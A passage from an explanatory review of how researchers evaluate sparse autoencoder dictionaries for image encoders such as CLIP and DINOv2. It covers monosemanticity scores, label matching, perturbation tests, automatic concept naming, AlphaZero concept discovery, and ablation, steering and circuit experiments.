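where aᵢ is the rescaled activation for image i and both sums cover all pairs of different images. An entry that responded to close-up photographs of koalas scored 0.9.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons or entries and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs from 71 people. The majority chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score therefore separates clear entries from muddled ones well but is nearly useless for ranking entries with similar scores.

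CLIP's own neurons scored about 0.01 on average, while a Matryoshka autoencoder with four entries per neuron averaged 0.23. Part of this difference comes from sparsity itself. An ordinary neuron activates to some degree on nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of the whole collection, whatever its strongest images show. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the averages were 0.48 for the neurons and 0.62 for the autoencoder.

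The highest scores are also easy to misread, because an entry can score 1.00 by responding to just two nearly identical photographs. Dictionaries with 64 entries per neuron contained an entry with that score, but their average was much lower (0.13 for the Matryoshka autoencoder on CLIP's last layer). Making the autoencoder sparser, from 50 active entries per image to one, raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37 but reduced the variance explained from 75% to 31%.

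### Matching entries to labels

A high similarity score doesn't show what an entry stands for, and its strongest examples can suggest a different meaning in each dataset. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead compared entries with existing human labels, as Network Dissection did for neurons. They used CUB, which has photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. For each dataset, they trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries.

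An entry counts as "on" for an image if its weight is above zero. Klotz and colleagues measure its match with a label by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision, P, is the share of images with the entry on that also have the label. Recall, R, is the share of images with the label that also have the entry on. Both equal 1 when the entry is on for exactly the images that have the label.

Feature splitting would make this test unfair, so Klotz and colleagues let a small group of entries represent a label. Their method picks the entry that fits best, sets aside the labelled images it covers, and looks for the entry that best fits the rest. It stops when adding another entry no longer improves F1, or when the group has three entries.

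Suppose images 1 to 4 show trees and image 5 does not. One entry is on for images 1 and 2, which show Christmas trees, and another is on for images 3, 4 and 5. The first entry alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Together, the two entries cover all four trees and one image without a tree, which raises F1 to 0.89.

The group counts as on if any of its entries is on. This works when a concept has split into kinds, but not when it has split into aspects. For "striped belly", Klotz and colleagues imagine one entry for stripes and another for the belly. Under this rule, the group would also be on for every striped wing and every plain belly.

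Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance, even before training, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. After this correction, groups of entries generally matched the labels better than single entries did. On the bird attributes with CLIP, however, every autoencoder scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings. The probes had a large advantage, since each was trained with the labels for its own attribute. Still, the embeddings contained much more readable information about the attributes than the dictionaries isolated, which matters if a dictionary is meant to list what an embedding contains.

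A low score can result from the entry, the labels or the choice of what to label, as the individual cases show. For "sports ball", the four strongest images for the matched entry were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. For "orange upperparts", the entries responded to orange birds, but three of the four were orange underneath. None of the top images for "purple underparts" showed that attribute, which is very rare in the collection. For "striped breast", the entries were correct for a bird that someone had labelled wrongly.

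Labels may also form a hierarchy. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with nested dictionaries sized to match the levels of biological classification. For each dictionary entry, they found the deepest level of classification shared by the images that activated it most strongly. The average depth was 3.3 for the first group of entries and 4.1 for the last, so later entries were somewhat more specific, although the second group averaged only 2.9.

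### Changing one thing in a picture

An entry can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labelled thing. For example, an entry that matches the label "tennis ball" may be responding to tennis courts. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, an attribute of the bird changes, such as its breast turning from solid to spotted, while its pose and the background stay the same. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, one kind of object disappears.

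For each pair, they check whether any entry in the matched group is on, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

δ = (after the edit) − (before the edit).

The perturbation score, TAPAScore, is the average δ for the attributes that the edits add minus the average δ for the attributes that the edits remove. If the "spotted" group always turns on and the "solid" group always turns off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. For the scenes, the edits only remove objects, so the maximum score is 1.

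In a blind check of the edits, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Groups of entries matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also switched on or off, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but for birds it is about one case in five.

The paper tests the scores before using them to compare autoencoders. A useful score should be much higher for a trained autoencoder than for one with random weights. Two common scores, MS and FMS, often failed this test. The average MS was almost the same for both autoencoders on both collections. FMS, a related measure of how well entries predict labelled attributes, was almost the same for birds but did separate the two autoencoders for scenes. A third measure, of how well an autoencoder preserves which images are close neighbours, was higher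 with random weights. The matching score was clearly lower with random weights, and TAPAScore was almost zero.

Klotz and colleagues note that the monosemanticity scores were designed for single entries rather than whole dictionaries. The scores may still help find the clearest entries in one dictionary. But researchers also compare average scores between dictionaries, and this failure is serious for that purpose. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with standard tests in language models.

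### When a larger dictionary responds worse

The two scores from Klotz and colleagues sometimes moved in opposite directions as the number of entries grew. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match with labels generally improved up to 2,048 entries, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. For CLIP's embeddings of everyday scenes, the match levelled off at 512 to 1,024 entries. TAPAScore then declined for three of the four kinds of autoencoder, one of them only at the largest size.

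A likely explanation is that a larger dictionary offers a wider choice of narrow entries, including some for things that usually appear with the labelled object. Three entries for tennis scenes might together match "sports ball" well. Removing the ball from the image would leave the court and the player, so the entries would stay active.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the evidence varies by encoder. With DINOv2, the decline at larger sizes was generally milder, and the Matryoshka autoencoder responded best to changes in birds with the largest dictionaries. The bird collection may also be too small for large dictionaries. Two kinds of autoencoder became worse at reconstructing unseen bird images as their dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. The recommendation may therefore not apply to dictionaries trained on far more images, such as Fel and colleagues'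 dictionary for DINOv2.

### A language model in place of a person

Chiaburu and colleagues avoided the need for labels by adapting a test from research on language models, in which a model describes a concept and then has to predict where it is active:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder's patch tokens.
2. Divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each of the 16 squares.
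3. For one dictionary entry, take five pictures that activate it strongly. Give a language model the captions and the entry's activation in each square, on a scale of 0 to 10, and ask what they have in common.
4. Give the model this description along with captions for ten other pictures, five that activate the entry strongly and five chosen at random. Ask it to predict the activation in every square.
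5. Calculate the correlation between the 160 predictions and the real activations. This is the entry's score.

The model described one entry as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. Its predictions from this description had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions as a control, the average score in one setting fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions contain.

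They also compared the model with people. Of 21 volunteers, 16 gave usable answers. The volunteers saw the pictures rather than captions, and rated each square as low, medium or high. One entry responded to branches and the other to water. The model predicted the activations better than the average person, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.51 for branches and 0.88 compared with 0.63 for water. Across 14 pictures, the model's scores and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

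That interval covers relationships from very weak to strong. Both entries were easy to describe, so the survey can't show whether people would struggle with the same entries as the model. The researchers also excluded volunteers whose descriptions of both entries were missing or very vague. Some of these volunteers may have put in little effort, but others may not have recognised the concepts, and excluding them would make the concepts look clearer than they were.

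The captions are the weakest part of the method. Each square of a standard picture is only 56 pixels wide, and the grid's position doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so it can cut a bird's head in half. The captioning model may describe "feathers" in several squares without mentioning the detail that matters. A person might see on a heatmap that an entry follows the outlines of objects, as some of DINOv2's do, but a caption is unlikely to mention where an outline runs. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that a low score could come from the captions or the language model rather than from an unclear concept.

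### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues applied this test and several standard measures to 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three image encoders and three image collections. One of the designs, matching pursuit, chooses entries one at a time, each to explain what the previous entries left over. The averages for each design are below.

| Autoencoder | Share of entries active | Variance explained | Language-model score | MS |
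|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50% | 96% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three designs reconstructed the embeddings about equally well, but their language-model scores differed by a factor of more than four. However, the first two designs were hardly sparse. Each patch activated about 6,100 entries, or 50% of them, compared with eight in Fel and colleagues' dictionary. The low scores of these two designs are therefore weak evidence about autoencoders that are sparse.

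Most pairs of measures, including MS and the language-model score, were not strongly correlated. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to establish that people can understand a dictionary. This is reasonable, but the disagreement involving MS may arise simply because the formula they print for it divides by the number of all image pairs instead of by the pairs' total weight. Pach and colleagues print the same formula, but their reported scores of up to 1.00 make sense only as weighted averages.

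The choice of divisor can change which entry scores higher. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs, and an entry is fully active for two photographs of koalas with a similarity of 0.9 and inactive for the rest. The weighted average is 0.9, but dividing by all pairs gives about 0.0002. Another entry is fully active for 50 unrelated photographs with an average similarity of 0.01. Its weighted average is 0.01, but dividing by all pairs gives about 0.0025, more than ten times the koala entry's score.

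If Chiaburu and colleagues' program follows their printed formula, it gives higher scores to entries that are active more often. Their results are consistent with this, since for every encoder and collection, MS was highest for the design with the most active entries and lowest for the one with the fewest. MS was also higher for DINOv2's own coordinates than for autoencoder entries in all four layers they compared, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found for CLIP. Repeating the comparison with the weighted average would show how much of the disagreement remains.

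Other results in the study don't depend on this formula. Under Chiaburu and colleagues' definition of the linear representation hypothesis, sparse weights and nearly perpendicular dictionary entries should occur together. In their experiments, sparser autoencoders tended to have more similar entries. But they measured similarity by the highest cosine between any two entries, so a single pair of near-duplicates could give a 12,288-entry dictionary nearly the worst possible score.

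### Naming concepts automatically

Some language models accept images directly, so they don't need captions. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, 2026) tested how to get accurate concept names from such a model. They showed GPT-4.1 up to 24 images that activate a concept, along with images that don't, and asked for a short label. The model then used the label to sort new images. Half of these activated the concept, so random answers would score 50%.

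They first tried this on computer-generated faces with known attributes, using directions from probes trained on those attributes. The model's labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. The true names scored below 100% because the probes didn't follow the attributes perfectly. This is good evidence that the method can name a concept that has a clear name.

Autoencoder entries were harder to label. With good settings, the labels scored about 67% for faces, 70% for microscope images of tissue and 71% for satellite images. Many of these entries may be unclear, or clear but difficult to put into words. The test also counts an image as positive if the entry is active at all, so a label can fit the images where the entry is strongly active and still fail on those where it is weakly active.

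Using 24 examples instead of one raised the score for faces from 48% to 61%. For the real images, the most strongly activating examples were among the worst to use. In tissue images, they gave labels that scored 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for examples drawn from a wider range of activations. One entry seemed to stand for pale staining but responded most strongly to empty slides, so a person who looked only at the top images would have given it the wrong name.

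Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of images that differed only in the concept. For faces, these pairs worked slightly better than using random images as negative examples (67.2% compared with 65.9%), since it is easy to imagine the same face without glasses. For tissue, they worked much worse (60.5% compared with 68.4%). Many concepts in tissue and satellite images, such as open water, describe the whole picture, so it isn't clear what the same image would look like without them.

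### Chess concepts that people did not have

A concept that nobody has named yet scores low on all these tests. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because programs play it better than any human and researchers can check whether an unfamiliar idea works. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

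They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task. To find one, they used AlphaZero's search, which compares possible continuations of a game. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations at step t of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ those for an inferior one. They looked for the vector v with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, for which

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step.

The two sides of the inequality must be separated by a margin, since otherwise v = 0 would be the solution. The vector then represents something that the better plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that the better plan has less of.

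Schut and colleagues kept only the vectors that passed two tests. The first tested whether another AI system could learn a vector's concept, by showing it positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether it got better at playing such positions. The system didn't improve when they used random vectors. The second tested whether the concept was new, by comparing the network's activations for AlphaZero's games with those for grandmasters' games. They kept vectors with information found only in AlphaZero's games. This is indirect evidence of novelty, because grandmasters may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

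In one position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

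Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried positions based on these concepts before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and chose its moves more often afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, says the results "show" an improvement. The published version uses "suggest", which is the better word for a study of four people. Some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle, or from learning to expect moves that look strange.

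### Recognising a concept or learning it

Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into what people already know. Their study supports this complaint, though only for one program and one game. Grandmasters could learn a concept from example positions and apply it to other positions, but they might have dismissed it as meaningless if they had only looked at the examples and tried to name it.

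Image encoders may also organise things in useful ways that people find odd. Schwalbe and colleagues grouped similar classes into trees for 13 models that embed both pictures and text, and compared the trees with hierarchies made by people. The text encoders' trees matched the human ones better, but the image encoders distinguished the classes better. One image-based tree grouped birds with deer under the name "avifaunal". A mismatch with human categories is therefore weak evidence that an embedding is badly organised.

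Recognition is still the right test for some purposes, such as when someone has to check a system's decision and needs an explanation in familiar terms. But to find out what an embedding contains, it makes more sense to test whether people can learn a concept from examples and then predict where it occurs in new images. That test would also count concepts with no name, including those missing from every set of labels.

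Testing whether people can learn a concept has its own weakness, because people can also learn patterns that don't matter. Heap and colleagues found entries in untrained language models that could be predicted very well from a description. Chess avoids much of this problem because good moves win games, regardless of what people call the ideas behind them. Most image collections have no equivalent measure of success, but medical images might. Pathologists could study examples of an unnamed entry from a tissue model, learn to spot it on new slides, and then check whether it improves their predictions of how patients fare. They could use random directions from the same model as a control.

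## Whether the network uses the concepts

In the two-neuron example of red and blue shapes, a probe reads colour perfectly even if the next layer responds only to shape. Real networks can also contain concepts that they don't use. A vision transformer adds to its patch tokens rather than replacing them, so information that an early layer used can remain in a token after nothing depends on it. A concept may also simply occur alongside one that the network uses. If most freight cars in the training photographs have graffiti, an entry for graffiti will often be active when a network answers "freight car". Being able to recognise that entry easily doesn't show that the graffiti contributed to the answer.

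Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept inside the network and observing the output. Ablation removes the concept, insertion adds it where it was absent, and steering strengthens or weakens it by a chosen amount.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests a whole ranking of concepts at once:

1. Rank the concepts in an image by how much they seem to matter to the class score.
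2. Remove the top concept, usually by setting its weight to zero, then run the rest of the network and record the score.
3. Remove the next concept as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the score against the share of concepts removed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose the class score is 5u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃ + u₄, and all four weights are 1. Removing the concepts in this order gives scores of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The area under the curve is 3.25 if straight lines join the points and the full width counts as 1. Removing the concepts in random order gives an average area of 5, and the reverse order gives 6.75. A small area means the most important concepts were ranked first.

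An insertion curve starts with all the concepts removed and adds them back in the same order. The scores are then 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10, and a larger area under the curve is better.

Deleting and inserting the same concept can give different results, because deletion tests whether the network needs the concept and insertion tests whether the concept is enough to change the output. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, two neurons copy the same input. Switching one off changes nothing, but switching one on when both are off changes the output.

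### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *GAN Dissection* (2018), using generators that draw scenes such as churches and conference rooms. They note that a generator's layer must contain information about every visible object, because the later layers draw the picture from it. They asked whether a small set of neurons controls each object.

They first matched neurons with objects much as Network Dissection does, except that a segmentation network labelled the generated pictures. One neuron matched dining tables with an overlap (IoU) of 0.34. They then measured the causal effect of a set of neurons on trees:

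effect = (tree pixels with the neurons on) − (tree pixels with the neurons off).

Both terms are averages over many pictures. "Off" means zero, and "on" means the neurons' average activity where trees occur. The layer they studied most has 512 neurons, and testing every set of 20 would take more than 10³⁵ experiments. Instead, they gave each neuron a setting between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (fully switched on or off), used gradient descent to find the settings with the largest effect, and kept the 20 neurons with the highest settings.

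Switching off more of the tree neurons in the church generator removed more trees but left the buildings in place. In generated conference rooms, switching off one set of 20 neurons removed most of the people, another set most of the curtains, and a third most of the windows. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs only made them smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Another possibility is that furniture depends on more than 20 neurons, since 65 neurons in a living-room generator matched sofas.

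They also switched on 20 door neurons at single positions in church scenes. This could add a door to a building, with a size, material and orientation that suited the wall, but it produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The change had a larger effect on the later layers near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with its surroundings, so a failed insertion doesn't prove that a network ignores a concept.

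The best evidence comes from 20 neurons that were active where generated pictures had visible faults. Switching them off improved the FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random neurons were switched off. General damage to the network would be unlikely to make its pictures more realistic.

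### Editing what a vision model represents

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) made similar edits to models that process photographs. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 entries on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. They also trained a linear probe that identified 200 bird species from CLIP's output with 79.9% accuracy.

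To edit an embedding x, they compute its rebuilt version x̂ and record the error, e = x − x̂. They then change one entry's weight from f to f′, rebuild the embedding, and add the error back. If d is the entry's vector, the result is

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d.

Everything else in the embedding stays as it was, including the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

Reducing the entry for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay changed the network's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing the entry for yellow feathers changed another answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing "sand" made a segmentation probe label the sand as ground or water, with little effect on other patches. Suppressing "car" also removed a van, so the entry was broader than its name.

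The bird results are convincing as individual cases, because general damage would rarely change the prediction to a species that differs in just the right way. But Stevens and colleagues found these examples by exploring entries by hand, and they don't report how often such edits succeed. In the segmentation experiment, only DINOv2's last layer and a probe the researchers trained come after the edit, so the experiment is better evidence of what a probe can use than of what DINOv2 uses.

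### How many entries can steer CLIP

Researchers can test CLIP without training a probe, because its output measures how well a picture matches any word. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 49,152 entries on a CLIP model. They raised one entry at a time to a very high value in every image patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

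The steerability score is based on squared changes in probability. It is about 1 if steering moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if steering spreads it evenly over n words. The threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to an even spread over about ten words. About 11% of the entries in layer 11 (1,322 of 12,000) passed, and about 100 of those moved all the probability to a single concept.

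The dictionary's entries gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and CLIP's own neurons to about 50. Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of each, which was about 12,000 entries but only 192 neurons. Relative to their number, the neurons gave access to more words, so the dictionary's advantage comes from its size.

Entries that failed the test may still matter. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some might work only together with others, or stand for something the vocabulary has no word for.

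Their ablations provide more practical evidence. CLIP can misclassify a picture if someone writes the name of another object on it. Removing 495 entries related to text raised accuracy on such pictures from 54% to 79% in one collection, and from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67% in two others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the written words had misled CLIP partly through those entries.

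A weaker result comes from celebrity photographs, where removing entries for blond hair improved gender classification in the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, which would mean that only six more were classified correctly.

### Readable entries that do not steer

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 entries of a CLIP dictionary for readability and steerability. The readability score measures how closely an entry's activity follows CLIP's own scores for the best-matching concept name. To measure steerability, they used LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures from CLIP's embeddings. They gave it a blank white picture, set one entry to a high value, and asked for one word describing the picture. The steerability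 score is the similarity between that word and the entry's name.

They counted an entry as high on a measure if it scored above the average. For steerability, they also tried a lower cut-off, the average score of CLIP's own neurons:

| Entries | Average as cut-off | Lower cut-off for steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and steerable | 18.8% | 29.1% |
| Readable only | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 43.4% |
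| Neither | 36.3% | 17.9% |

The share of useful entries depends heavily on the cut-off, but readability hardly predicts steerability with either one. With the average as cut-off, 49% of the readable entries were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. With the lower cut-off, the figures were 75% and 71%. Choosing entries whose images look clear therefore makes steering only slightly more likely to work.

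The labels may explain part of this. An entry with the wrong name gets a low steerability score even if it always steers LLaVA towards the same thing. Steerability also depends on the model that receives the embedding. Kulkarni and colleagues compared scores for 1,329 concepts in LLaVA and in an image generator and found a correlation of only 0.06, although the two systems also used different CLIP models and layers.

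To fix this, they discard more than half of the dictionary's entries and add new ones trained to match concepts that the user chooses. This raised the average steerability from 0.203 to 0.250, which makes the dictionary a better tool for control. But steering with an added concept doesn't show that CLIP already used that concept.

### Following concepts through a whole network

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests how concepts in different layers work together. It trains a sparse autoencoder at every layer of three vision transformers and links the entries of neighbouring layers. The importance of a link from entry u to a later entry d is

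(change in class score per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − its median).

If one more unit of "green" adds 0.5 to "Granny Smith", one more unit of "Granny Smith" adds 2 to the class score, and "green" is 3 above its median, the link has an importance of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. To build what is called a circuit, the method selects the most important entries in the last layer, then works backwards, choosing the entries most strongly linked to those already selected.

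In one circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the early layers have entries for green. Entries for round shapes appear by layer 6, for round fruit by layer 8, and for Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9.

To test a circuit, the method keeps its entries and sets the others to their median values. Faithfulness is

(score with only the circuit − score with no circuit) / (full score − score with no circuit).

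These are the results for 1,500 ImageNet pictures:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected entries | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected entries do much better than neurons chosen the same way, which is decent evidence that the dictionaries found more useful units. But each percentage summarises circuits of many sizes, from no entries to all of them, so the 94.1% doesn't apply to a circuit small enough to draw. The circuit for the apple, for example, shows only three entries per layer.

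The reverse test, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else, is less informative. By the paper's measure, removing the selected entries lowered the score by more than 99%, but removing random entries also lowered it by 78 to 90%.

Researchers tested a model on seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each class, they found the cue's entry in the circuit of a single picture and removed it. They then measured how well the model distinguished pictures of the class from pictures that contained only the cue, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, which shows that the original model had used these cues. Overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). A method that analyses all the training pictures in each class reached 0.917, so removing one entry per class gave about four fifths of that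 method's improvement.

### Changes outside the normal range

An intervention can create an embedding that no real image would produce. Suppose concepts A and B always occur together with equal weights, and a later neuron computes ReLU(B − A). The neuron is zero for every real image, so training never adjusts its effect on the output. Removing A alone activates the neuron and can change the answer, even if the network doesn't use A for anything else.

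Strong steering carries the same risk. Joseph and colleagues mention it as one reason some entries spread probability over hundreds of words. If concepts are regions, steering should also fail beyond a region's edge.

Researchers can reduce the problem by setting a weight to its median, or to its value in another real image, rather than to zero. They can also limit steering to weights that occur naturally, and check that random changes of the same size have less effect. A specific result is also hard to attribute to an unnatural embedding, which could easily produce a wrong answer but is much less likely to produce the right species of grey bird or a more realistic picture.

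### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

Even if an autoencoder misses only a small part of an embedding, that part may matter. CRAFT's reconstructions, for example, made a network much worse at recognising trains. Stevens and colleagues prevent this damage by adding the missed part back, but it may contain some of the concept. If an entry captures 80% of the blue in an embedding, ablating it leaves the other 20%, which may be enough for the classifier. An unchanged answer is then weak evidence that the network doesn't use blue.

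The residual replacement model deals with this by including each layer's error as a separate item in the circuit. In the apple example, the error seems to play a significant role between layers 8 and 9, where the entry for Granny Smiths first appears, so the explanation has a gap at its most interesting step.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that removing a dictionary entry that was neither readable nor steerable increased the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, as removing one that was both. A dictionary's clearest entries may therefore describe a fairly small part of what the layer contains. Researchers could measure how much this matters by replacing one image's reconstruction error with another's and reporting how much the output changes.

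### When simple methods do as well

If a dictionary has found the units a network works in, it should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the language model Gemma-2-9B with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Its sparse probes used the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two answers. The paper compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the embeddings, including logistic regression.

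Reporting the best of many probes would favour whichever method had more attempts. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with sparse probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including sparse probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was rare either. Sparse probes also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

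An entry can detect a narrower concept than its name suggests. For example, an entry for "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English, where guessing would score 0.5, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

This study tests whether concepts can be read from language models, not whether the models use them. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that even a perfect dictionary might improve probes only slightly, since ordinary probes already work well. Their results are still a good reason to include simple baselines in steering experiments. Kulkarni and colleagues cite *AxBench* (2025), in which simple methods steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. They also cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue that autoencoders steer well if researchers select the right entries. Both can be true, because an average over all entries includes many that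 barely steer the model.

### An experiment that would show use

In a stronger test, researchers could edit a photograph of a blue jay to make its feathers grey, leaving everything else the same. They would run both versions through the network, then replace only the "blue feathers" weight in the original's embedding with the weight from the grey version. This keeps the weight within its normal range, although its combination with the other weights could still be unusual.

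Suppose the network's score for "blue jay" is 8 for the original photograph and 3 for the grey version. If copying the entry's weight from the grey version lowers the score to 4, the entry accounts for (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 80% of the effect of changing the colour. Repeating this on many new pictures, with the entry chosen beforehand, would give an average effect rather than a few good examples. If the share is low, researchers should copy groups of related entries and then the error, because either could also represent the colour.

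The same experiment needs two comparisons. The first is with random changes of equal size, which should have little effect. The second is with the average difference between embeddings of blue and grey birds, which can be computed without a sparse autoencoder. If that direction accounts for just as much of the effect, the network still uses the colour, but the sparse autoencoder wasn't needed to show it.
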